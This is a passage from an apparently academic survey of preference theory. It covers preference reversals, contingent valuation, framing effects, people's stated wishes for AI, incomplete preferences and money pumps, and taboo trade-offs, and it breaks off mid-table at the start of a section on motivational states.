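Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Under the version of that hypothesis that best fit the data, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common. But students chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5 per cent of the responses, and chose the $ bet and priced the P bet higher in only 3.1 per cent. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't.

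Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. To choose, they compare the bets feature by feature and give more weight to the chance of winning. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets fits this account. Changing the size of the possible win affected only people's prices, and changing the size of the possible loss affected only their choices.

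A third experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. After each of 14 men named his price for a bet, the wheel generated an offer. He sold if the offer was at least his price, and otherwise he played the bet. Under this rule, his best strategy was to name what the bet was worth to him. A man who asks $6 for a bet worth $4 to him may miss an offer of $5, and one who asks $3 may have to sell for $3.50. Six of the men still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who include the transcript of his interview, report that one man chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points three times in a row, but finally priced the bet he had rejected at 550 points and the one he had chosen at 400. A dealer could use him as a money pump, like the stamp collector, and gain 150 points a round.

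Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the men and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how such a money pump would work. The other two insisted that both of their answers were right. Another man explained that his assessment of the $ bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

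The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* reports experiments *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979)

 describes as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Grether and Plott considered a long list of innocent explanations, including confusion, weak incentives and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. The reversals survived. When the stakes were imaginary, people who had chosen the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet 56 per cent of the time, and when the stakes were real they did so 70 per cent of the time. Casino patrons in Las Vegas reversed too, as Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report.

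### A price for birds

Governments sometimes need a price for things that nobody buys, such as the survival of wild birds. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a change and ask people how much they would pay for it. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use such a survey to calculate damages and hired a research group to examine the method.

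Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires described migrating waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil and asked respondents how much they would pay for covers to keep the birds out. There were different versions of the questionnaire, and each respondent read only one.

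| Birds saved each year | Described as a share of the population | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues, the average amount people said they would pay to save birds rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Economists call this scope insensitivity. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys are too inaccurate for setting damages. That conclusion favored Exxon, which sponsored the study, although one of the team later wrote that the company had not influenced how they ran it.

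The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that people who answer such questions are expressing an ideological commitment, and he and Jack Knetsch later argued that they are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing. On this reading, a shopper who answers $25 is expressing that she values wild birds. She isn't pricing a particular number of them, so there is no reason for her answer to rise with the number. Many economists reply that her motive is irrelevant as long as she would really pay. But a court that wants to know how much worse 200,000 bird deaths are than 2,000 needs an answer that depends on the number of deaths.

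In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) defends the method by listing more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued larger and smaller versions of something and the payments differed significantly. He blames the exceptions mostly on small samples, poor descriptions and hurried settings such as shopping malls. The percentages in the bird questionnaire probably contributed too, since "less than 1%" and "about 2%" sound similar. Still, he concedes that the mall study is probably evidence of insensitivity.

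One study on Carson's list shows that a statistically significant effect can be small. Schkade and Payne gave the same bird questionnaire to about 30 people per version and had them think aloud as they answered. Once Carson drops the two largest answers, the averages are $54, $62 and $88, so the average payment less than doubles when the number of birds goes up a hundredfold.

It is hard to say how much the amounts people say they would pay should rise with the number of birds, because someone may reasonably care more about the first 2,000 birds than about the next 2,000. One test allows for this by checking whether what a person would pay for a whole programme equals what she would pay for part of it plus what she would then pay for the rest. Carson objects that tests of the size of the effect rest on strong assumptions about people's preferences. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in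 *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that let them judge the size of the response, and concluded that it was too small in all three. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had run one of those studies, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it.

More recent results are better for the method and show that people can take quantities into account in surveys of this kind. Chung (2025) showed people remote ecosystems in virtual reality or on video and found that payments rose with the amount protected, with elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576. At those rates, doubling the amount protected raises the payment by about half, and a hundredfold increase raises it about fifteenfold.

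Answers still depend heavily on the form of the question. In a separate survey about oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people to name an amount they would pay and others whether they would pay a stated amount. Only 3 per cent of the first group named $1,000 or more, but 34 per cent of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes. Many economists now recommend the yes-or-no form. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 sets of answers to such questions. On average, 23 per cent of respondents said yes at or near the highest amount proposed. Nobody asked them how much more they would pay, so the final estimate depends heavily on what the statistician assumes about them.

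### Constructed or discovered?

Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences as they answer. Caleb Warren, Peter McGraw and Leaf Van Boven argue in *Values and preferences* (2011) that part of the dispute over this idea arises because researchers mean different things by "construct". In a weak sense, it means that people work out an answer when asked, which is obviously true. Hardly anyone has a price ready for a bet they have never seen, just as hardly anyone has the product of 17 and 24 ready, though the multiplication still has a right answer. The controversial claim is that a question about preferences may have no right answer, because people's answers depend on features of the question that they themselves would call irrelevant.

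Plott took the opposite view in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have underlying preferences but respond impulsively in unfamiliar situations. On this view, reversals are mistakes due to inexperience, and with practice, feedback and real consequences, people's choices come to reflect what they want.

Practice reduces preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether observed reversals in the first round of an auction, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they decided. The usual reversals became less frequent, though they remained more common than the opposite kind.

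These findings show answers becoming consistent with one another, but Plott's view requires them to become consistent with a preference that existed before the practice began. Collins and James (2015) found fewer reversals when the pricing task more closely resembled a choice between two options, which could happen without anyone learning what they want. Auctions also show people what others will pay. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions drifted towards earlier market prices, even though those prices carried no information about what the item was worth to the bidder. In the experiment with social security numbers, nearly everyone offered more for the better bottle of wine than for the ordinary one, but people with higher final digits offered more for wine, so an arbitrary number influenced the level of their prices even though the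 prices were consistent with each other.

A better test would train two groups differently, for example in markets with high and low starting prices, and then ask both the same new question some weeks later. The groups should give similar answers if practice uncovers preferences, but their answers should still differ according to their training if practice creates them. The existing evidence on attitudes to risk is unfavourable to Plott's view. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues collected 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (2025) and found systematic violations of procedure invariance, the principle that the method of measuring a preference should not affect the result. Plott could reply that brief experiments give people little chance to practise.

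Both views may be right about different preferences. When researchers ask the same person about several amounts of something good, Carson notes, she almost always offers more for more. A shopper who would pay $25 in any version of the bird survey presumably still prefers saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000. She has a settled ranking of the two outcomes but no settled rate at which to exchange birds for dollars, since nothing in her life has required one. (Other respondents decline to name a price because they object to trading such things for money at all.)

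### Different words, different questions

People sometimes give different answers when the same options are worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Some critics suspect that readers take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the options different. If readers understand the options alike, at least some of them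 would have answered differently had they read the other version, and there is no more reason to treat one answer as their real preference than the other.

Other questions look alike but can get different answers. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people both questions about pairs of options. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six hours. Across all the pairs, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time.

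The remaining answers differed systematically. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped predict what they would choose, even after allowing for how happy they expected to be. This supports Hausman's distinction between preference and expected advantage, at least if we equate advantage with happiness. A government that used happiness surveys to decide what its citizens prefer would usually be right, but it would tend to go wrong where they care about something other than happiness. The choices were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of report and doesn't test either against behaviour.

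People can also answer differently when asked to describe something than when asked to judge it. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), showed people online comments and pictures of dogs, clothes and meals. For the dogs, one group said whether each animal had certain features, such as looking aggressive. Another group read a building's rule against aggressive dogs and said whether each animal broke it. The rule forbade exactly the features the first group was looking for, but the first group's descriptions implied more violations than the second group found. The average gap ranged from about 8 per cent for the clothes to about 20 per cent for the dogs.

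People may be more lenient when their judgment has consequences for somebody, or they may consider what the rule is for. Whatever the reason, someone who collects people's descriptions and then applies the rule will be stricter than the people who gave them. Balagopalan and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on the descriptive labels made the same error.

### What people say they want from AI

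Developers of AI models commonly show people two responses and ask which is better. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead analysed answers from PRISM, an earlier survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote a few sentences in their own words about the principles an AI model should always follow.

Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Of those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. Respondents openly disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which people can't express by choosing between two responses.

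The half of these people who didn't mention truthfulness may still care whether an AI model tells the truth, since some may have taken it for granted. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what was uppermost in people's minds. Classifying the answers also took judgment. Two human coders reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements about meaning are more informative than the percentages, because they show that people can endorse the same word and want different behaviour.

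Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also see models still making things up as a sign that developers have failed to identify what users prefer. This is less convincing, since a developer may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

### What a question has to settle

Researchers have to tell respondents what they are evaluating, including what will happen otherwise. Carson gives the example of a habitat that shelters five endangered species. If researchers tell one group that buying it will protect all five and another group that it will protect two, the second group may sensibly reason that the other three live there too, and offer just as much. Similarly, in a survey about Kentucky horse farms, people were willing to pay less to preserve all the farms than to preserve three quarters of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could preserve them all.

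The question must also make clear which attitude it is about: what the respondent would choose, what she would enjoy, what she thinks is good, or what she thinks a rule requires. Changing a single word can change which attitude that is. In an experiment that Stanley Payne described in 1951, 82 per cent of people agreed that something "should" be done to make it easier to pay medical bills, but 63 per cent agreed that something "might" be done.

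People can have good reasons to change their answers when they learn more. When a survey described three successive rises in the level of California's Mono Lake, people valued the first two highly and the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers, very little. Respondents who knew only how far the water would rise could not have taken the towers into account. Researchers should therefore report what people knew when they answered, and shouldn't treat a change of mind after learning more as a sign that they had no preference.

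Finally, people need to know whose point of view to take. Payne also found that 92 per cent responded favourably to a statement about other people paying monthly for hospital insurance, but only 66 per cent to one about doing so themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly complain that people comparing AI responses have no way to separate what they would like for themselves from what they think would be good for the public.

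Suppose a hospital wants to know what its nurses think of twelve-hour shifts. The question "Do you support longer shifts?" doesn't specify the alternative, the pay, or whose interests to consider. The hospital could instead ask, "If you could work six twelve-hour shifts a fortnight instead of nine eight-hour ones, for the same pay, which would you choose, considering only your own life?" A nurse might choose the longer shifts and still think them worse for patients, so the hospital would need to ask about patients separately and tell her what it knows about errors at the end of a long shift. Some interviewers also ask what people focus on when they choose. If her answer still changes with the order of the options, the hospital should record that she is undecided.

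## Can everything a person cares about be put on one scale?

A nurse who is still undecided about longer shifts after a careful interview may need more time or information. Or she may have no ranking to discover, because pay, free evenings and her patients' safety are too different to compare. But people compare very different things whenever they take a job or rent a flat, and decision analysts have a method for putting such comparisons into numbers.

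### Adding up scores

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method, called multi-attribute utility theory, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The method scores each option on everything that matters to the decision and combines the scores into one number. One of their cases was a new airport for Mexico City. Planners had to weigh costs against noise, deaths and the number of people who would lose their homes, and they would still have had to make a choice if they had refused to compare these.

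Suppose the nurse is choosing between a hospital job and a school job, and cares about pay, free evenings and the journey to work. An analyst scores each job on all three from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best among the jobs she has looked at. To find the weight for pay, the analyst asks her to imagine a job with the best pay on her list but the worst evenings and the worst journey. The analyst then finds this job's utility the same way as for the nurse's dinner, using a lottery between a job that is best on all three and one that is worst on all three. If the imagined job's utility is 0.5, pay has a weight of 0.5.

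| | Weight | Hospital | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Free evenings | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Journey to work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The hospital's total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, so it wins by a hair.

Adding up the scores in this way requires additive independence, which means that her ranking of lotteries depends only on the separate chances of each level of pay, each number of evenings and each journey, not on how these are combined. To test this, the analyst offers her two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings the best pay and the best evenings, and tails brings the worst of both. In the second, heads brings the best pay with the worst evenings, and tails brings the reverse. Both tosses give her the same chances of the best pay and of the best evenings, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between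 them. But she may well prefer the second, because it guarantees her either the best pay or the best evenings.

That would not defeat the method. If her attitude to risks with pay does not depend on how many evenings she has free, and vice versa, the analyst can use a formula with an extra term:

u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores for pay and evenings, and k₁ and k₂ are their weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.6, the last term is −0.3·u₁·u₂, so having both good things is worth less than the sum of what each is worth alone.

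The method's numbers only record how much pay she would give up for free evenings, or the reverse, so the two don't have to be the same kind of thing. A more serious problem is that she may have no exact weights. If the weight for pay were 0.45 and the weight for evenings 0.35, the hospital would score 0.60 and the school 0.665. If both sets of weights seem reasonable to her and she can think of nothing that favours either, the method cannot determine which job she prefers.

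### A slightly better career

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one of them would make it the better of the two. But a legal career with a slightly higher salary does not seem better than the musical career either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument:

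1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+ would be better than B.

The argument works for preferences too, with "she prefers A to B" in place of "A is better than B". Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Raiffa, who later helped develop the method of adding up scores.

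The extra salary is large enough for her to notice, since she would at once choose the better-paid legal career over the other legal career if those were her only options. The third premise is the one to question, and philosophers disagree about how to explain the cases in which it seems true.

| Diagnosis | Is one career better, or are they equal? | Why can't she rank them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | She doesn't know enough about them |
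| Incomparability | No | There is no relation between them to find |
| Parity | No | They are related in a fourth way |
| Vagueness | Yes, but it is indeterminate which | "Better" has borderline cases |

Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. But Chang notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have also used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

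Ignorance is a good explanation of many hard choices. If she can't tell within $20,000 a year what a legal career would be worth to her, she should say she doesn't know whether another $500 makes it the better career. That answer doesn't support the third premise. But ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the facts are plain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences mentions a person who can't say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, though she knows what each loss would be. More facts or reflection might still lead her to a ranking, but she might reasonably reach any of several rankings, or none.

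Raz held that the two careers are incomparable, and that the person choosing has good reasons for each and would be justified in taking either. Chang denies that a choice between truly incomparable options can be rational, since no comparison between them supports it. She argues that the options in hard cases are usually comparable. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but they worked in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since neither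 artist is more creative, and they are not equally creative, she concludes that they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap. The objection seems right to methodical sceptics of such chains, and it removes the main support for parity without refuting it.

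The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has shown how parity could exist without a fourth kind of preference. On his account, one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits them to prefer either. One person comparing the two careers may then prefer law and another music, without either making a mistake.

Broome thinks that vagueness explains the cases and leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose we compare one musical career with a range of legal careers, from miserable to magnificent. The musical career is clearly better than the worst legal careers, and the best legal careers are clearly better than it. Suppose also that there is a zone in the middle where it is false that music is better and false that law is better. Since "better" is vague, the zone should have a blurred upper edge, containing legal careers for which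 it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is. But by what Broome calls the collapsing principle, if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Law is therefore better in these borderline cases, so the edge cannot be blurred. Broome concludes that there is no such zone, only a range of legal careers for which it is indeterminate which is better.

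The collapsing principle is the weak point of Broome's proof, and critics have produced many counterexamples to it. But vagueness can be the right explanation even if the proof fails. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. People already accept that "bald" and "tall" have borderline cases, so it is a small step to accept that "better" has them too.

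### A set of utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent the small-improvement pattern, since it leaves no gaps in a ranking. The mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed his approach in 2004. In the resulting model, a person has a set of utility functions, U, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if they all agree:

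A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

For lotteries, expected utilities replace utilities. Suppose A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a higher salary, B is the musical career, and U contains two functions.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

These two functions produce the small-improvement pattern. Both put A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. But u₁ puts A above B and u₂ puts B above A, so she has no ranking of those two. She isn't indifferent either, since that would require each function to give them the same number. Replacing A with A+ still gives no ranking against B, because u₁ still puts law higher and u₂ still puts music higher.

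Suppose she gives u₁ a weight of w and u₂ a weight of 1 − w. Then A is worth 1 + 2w, A+ is worth 1.2 + 2w and B is worth 3 − 2w. A is better than B when w is above 0.5, and A+ is better than B when w is above 0.45. If she accepts all weights from 0.4 to 0.6, she can't rank either legal career against music. If she accepts only weights from 0.46 to 0.54, she still can't rank A against B, but she prefers A+ to B. The small-improvement argument therefore works only when the improvement is small compared with her uncertainty about the weights.

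*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) instead gives each option an upper and a lower utility, and applies the idea to the 2018 elections in Ohio. But these intervals can lose information. In the example, A ranges from 1 to 3 and A+ from 1.2 to 3.2. If an option counts as better only when its lowest utility exceeds the other's highest, A+ does not count as better than A, even though both utility functions favour it. Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers might still represent options that no single number can.

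The model is also compatible with both the vagueness view, which can treat each function as one way of making "better" precise, and the parity view, which can treat each as one set of preferences that reason permits.

A person with incomplete preferences can still choose. If a rational choice has to be at least as good as every alternative, she has no rational choice among A, A+ and B. Sen requires only that no alternative be better. By that standard she may choose A+ or B, but not A, because A+ is better. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, likewise conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

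The philosopher Caspar Hare described a harder case, involving risk, in 2010. B+ is a slightly improved musical career, with utilities of 1.2 and 3.2. One gamble yields A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. Another yields B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes, yet the first gamble guarantees her an improved career. The model ranks the first gamble higher, because its expected utility is 2.2 on both functions and the second's is 2. This seems right, since both gambles offer the same chances of law and music and only the first improves each career.

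### Trading down without a mistake

The money pump in the stamp shop worked because the collector preferred each new stamp to the last. A dealer can also try to exploit someone who merely has gaps in her ranking. Suppose she starts with A+, the better-paid legal career:

1. The dealer offers B in exchange for A+. She ranks neither above the other, so she may accept.
2. The dealer offers A in exchange for B. Again she ranks neither above the other, so she may accept.
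3. The dealer offers A+ in exchange for A and a small fee. If the fee lowers each utility by 0.1, she would move from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1.1), so she prefers to accept.

She is back where she started, minus the fee. Even if she stops after the second trade, she holds A when she could have kept A+.

This argument is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, because she doesn't have to accept the first two trades. It shows only that she could lose money without ever choosing something she ranks lower than what she has. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than something she has already given up. After trading A+ for B, she would then refuse A, which stops the pump. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites recent work on such agents in arguing that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

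The rule makes her choices depend on the past. Suppose two musicians have the same preferences, and each can now take the legal career A. The one who gave up A+ to become a musician must refuse, while the one who never had A+ may accept. A critic can object that neither can have A+ now, and that an unavailable option is no reason to turn down an available one.

A defender can answer that the first musician is carrying out a plan. If she had foreseen all the offers, she would have compared the possible outcomes and ruled out ending with A when she could end with A+. Refusing A later is part of that plan. This is convincing when she did foresee the offers. If the second offer surprises her, it is less clear why she should act as though she had planned for it, as the rule requires.

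Broome answers that choosing law over music is also a decision against any less attractive musical career. A person may change her mind, even if she ends up worse off, provided she disowns the earlier choice. She is in a "puzzling condition" only if she endorses both decisions at once. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career needs commitment to succeed, and that a person may come to care more about the one she has chosen. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, committing to one can itself create a reason to stick with it. Hsieh's reply suits careers better than things people can trade quickly, but all three replies imply that her earlier choice can matter to what she should do next. An observer who sees only her refusal of A will conclude that she prefers music to law, though she may have no such preference.

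### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

A person who has to choose will pick something even if she has no preference, so experimenters need another sign that preferences are incomplete. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked students to choose between two urns of red and black balls in 21 decisions. Students won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. They knew the proportions of red and black in the first urn, and these changed by five percentage points between decisions. The proportions in the second urn were unknown and stayed the same. Students could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a random device would then choose for them.

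Suppose a student considers the unknown urn as good as a 42 per cent chance of winning. She should choose the known urn when its chance is 45 per cent or more, and the unknown one when it is 40 per cent or less. Anyone who values the unknown urn at one fixed chance can be indifferent between the urns at no more than one value of the known urn's chance. But if she thinks the unknown urn's chance could be anything from 33 to 47 per cent, and ranks one urn above the other only when it is better across that whole range, she has no ranking when the known urn's chance is 35, 40 or 45 per cent.

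Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of the 55 students, excluding those who had made plainly bad choices at either end of the list. Of these, 48 per cent ticked the middle option at least twice. Only about 10 per cent did so in a separate experiment that replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation. In another experiment, raising the prize for the unknown urn to €20 shifted the middle choices towards higher known chances, as would be expected if preferences were incomplete.

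However, some people may prefer to choose at random. Someone who dislikes unknown chances can reduce her exposure to them by tossing a coin to choose the urn, and she can have a complete ranking in which the coin toss comes first. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, ran a further experiment to separate the two explanations. Of the participants who showed the repeated pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as a taste for randomising would predict, and the rest behaved in a way that fitted both. Since about half of all participants had shown the pattern, incompleteness is the better explanation for roughly a quarter of all participants.

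Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, had participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. Participants could give a range of chances of winning that they considered as good as each bet, and could also mix the two bets. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that did not were often incompatible even with a very broad class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. This is good evidence of gaps in people's rankings of bets. But everyone wanted the money, and the gaps came from not knowing which shape was larger, which participants could have settled with a ruler.

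In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to separate people's uncertainty about the facts from their uncertainty about what they want. They asked 639 people to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid that person according to the choice the estimate implied they would make in a new question. They ignored "don't know" answers when making the estimate, so participants had a reason to give one when they were unsure.

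Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Participants distinguished "don't know" from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two equally and fewer than 1 per cent answered "don't know". They also tended to answer "don't know" about gambles that differed more from each other than the gambles they ranked equally. Among new participants who knew the exact chances, 37 per cent still answered "don't know" at least once. Uncertainty about the word of the day therefore explains little of the result, and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of it to people's unsettled attitudes to risk.

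Nielsen and Rigotti also made participants choose between the same gambles without extra answers such as "don't know". In 14 per cent of cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Counting these reversals as hidden incompleteness raises the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98 per cent. Reversals were most common for the gambles that drew the most "don't know" answers from others, which supports this reading. But the reversals could also be mistakes or changes of mind, which Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge they cannot rule out.

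The 39 per cent figure is better evidence of indecision than of incomparability. In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments behind symbols and wrote others as long sums, and 76 per cent of participants then answered "don't know" at least once. Someone who could easily rank the gambles after doing the arithmetic might give that answer. Experiments that let people postpone a choice have the same problem. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants could pay half a euro or half a pound to postpone choosing, and they might do so either because they had no favourite or because finding it took too much effort. Records of choices alone are even harder to use. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete ranking can be computationally hard.

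All these experiments used money prizes, so they provide little evidence about whether people can rank law against music. A direct test would be to find two options that someone cannot rank, improve one slightly, give her time and all the facts she wants, and then ask her to rank them again.

### Refusing to compare

People sometimes understand a comparison but object to making it. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. She is likely to be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money. He thinks a person who would take the offer isn't acting against reason, but is not capable of that kind of relationship.

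Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to such comparisons, or "taboo trade-offs". They asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge ordinary purchases, such as food and legal services, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt orphans. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians showed little outrage at either. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had just read about the taboo sales.

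In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In another, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. He decided either quickly or after long thought.

| Robert's decision | Outrage after a quick decision | Outrage after long thought |
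|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of spending the money elsewhere | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chooses between the two boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and using the money for something else, readers thought worse of him if he hesitated before saving Johnny. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him for hesitating. Most readers had a clear view of what he should do with the money and objected to his treating it as an open question, so difficulty in comparing the options doesn't explain their disapproval.

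The experiment is therefore evidence that people are reluctant to trade, or to tolerate others' trading, not that their preferences are incomplete. It doesn't show whether people mainly fear being seen to trade, because Tetlock and colleagues did not compare public answers with private ones. They believe that people want to convince themselves of their own worth as well as impress others. They also point out that people who call a value infinitely important may choose against it when upholding it means giving up something else.

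Feeling a loss after a choice doesn't show that the options were incomparable. The philosopher James Griffin observed that someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate can still miss the chocolate.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Robert could say that better equipment would save other children. If his critics then agree to spend the money on equipment, they can rank the options after all, although the new description may have created their ranking rather than revealed one they already had.

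## How can the reasons behind preferences be represented?

Two nurses would both rather work overtime than have dinner with a friend. One needs the money, and the other is worried about her short-staffed ward. If the hospital brings in agency staff, only the second nurse has a reason to change her plans, and if it cuts overtime pay, only the first does. Nobody could predict this difference from their rankings, which are the same. Researchers in several fields have therefore built models that also include what a person values in each option.

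### Properties that move a person

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) derive a person's preferences from the properties of her options. The properties that affect her preferences at a given time make up her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks bundles of properties. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside M and weighs what is left:

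A ≽ B in state M if and only if {properties in M that A has} ≥ {properties in M that B has}.

Suppose overtime pays extra and helps the ward, dinner lets the nurse see her friend, and an evening at home lets her rest. Suppose also that she ranks bundles in this order, where ∅ is the empty bundle:

{pay, ward} > {friend} > {pay} > {rest} > ∅.

| What moves her (M) | Overtime | Dinner | Home | Her ranking |
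|---|---|---|---|---|
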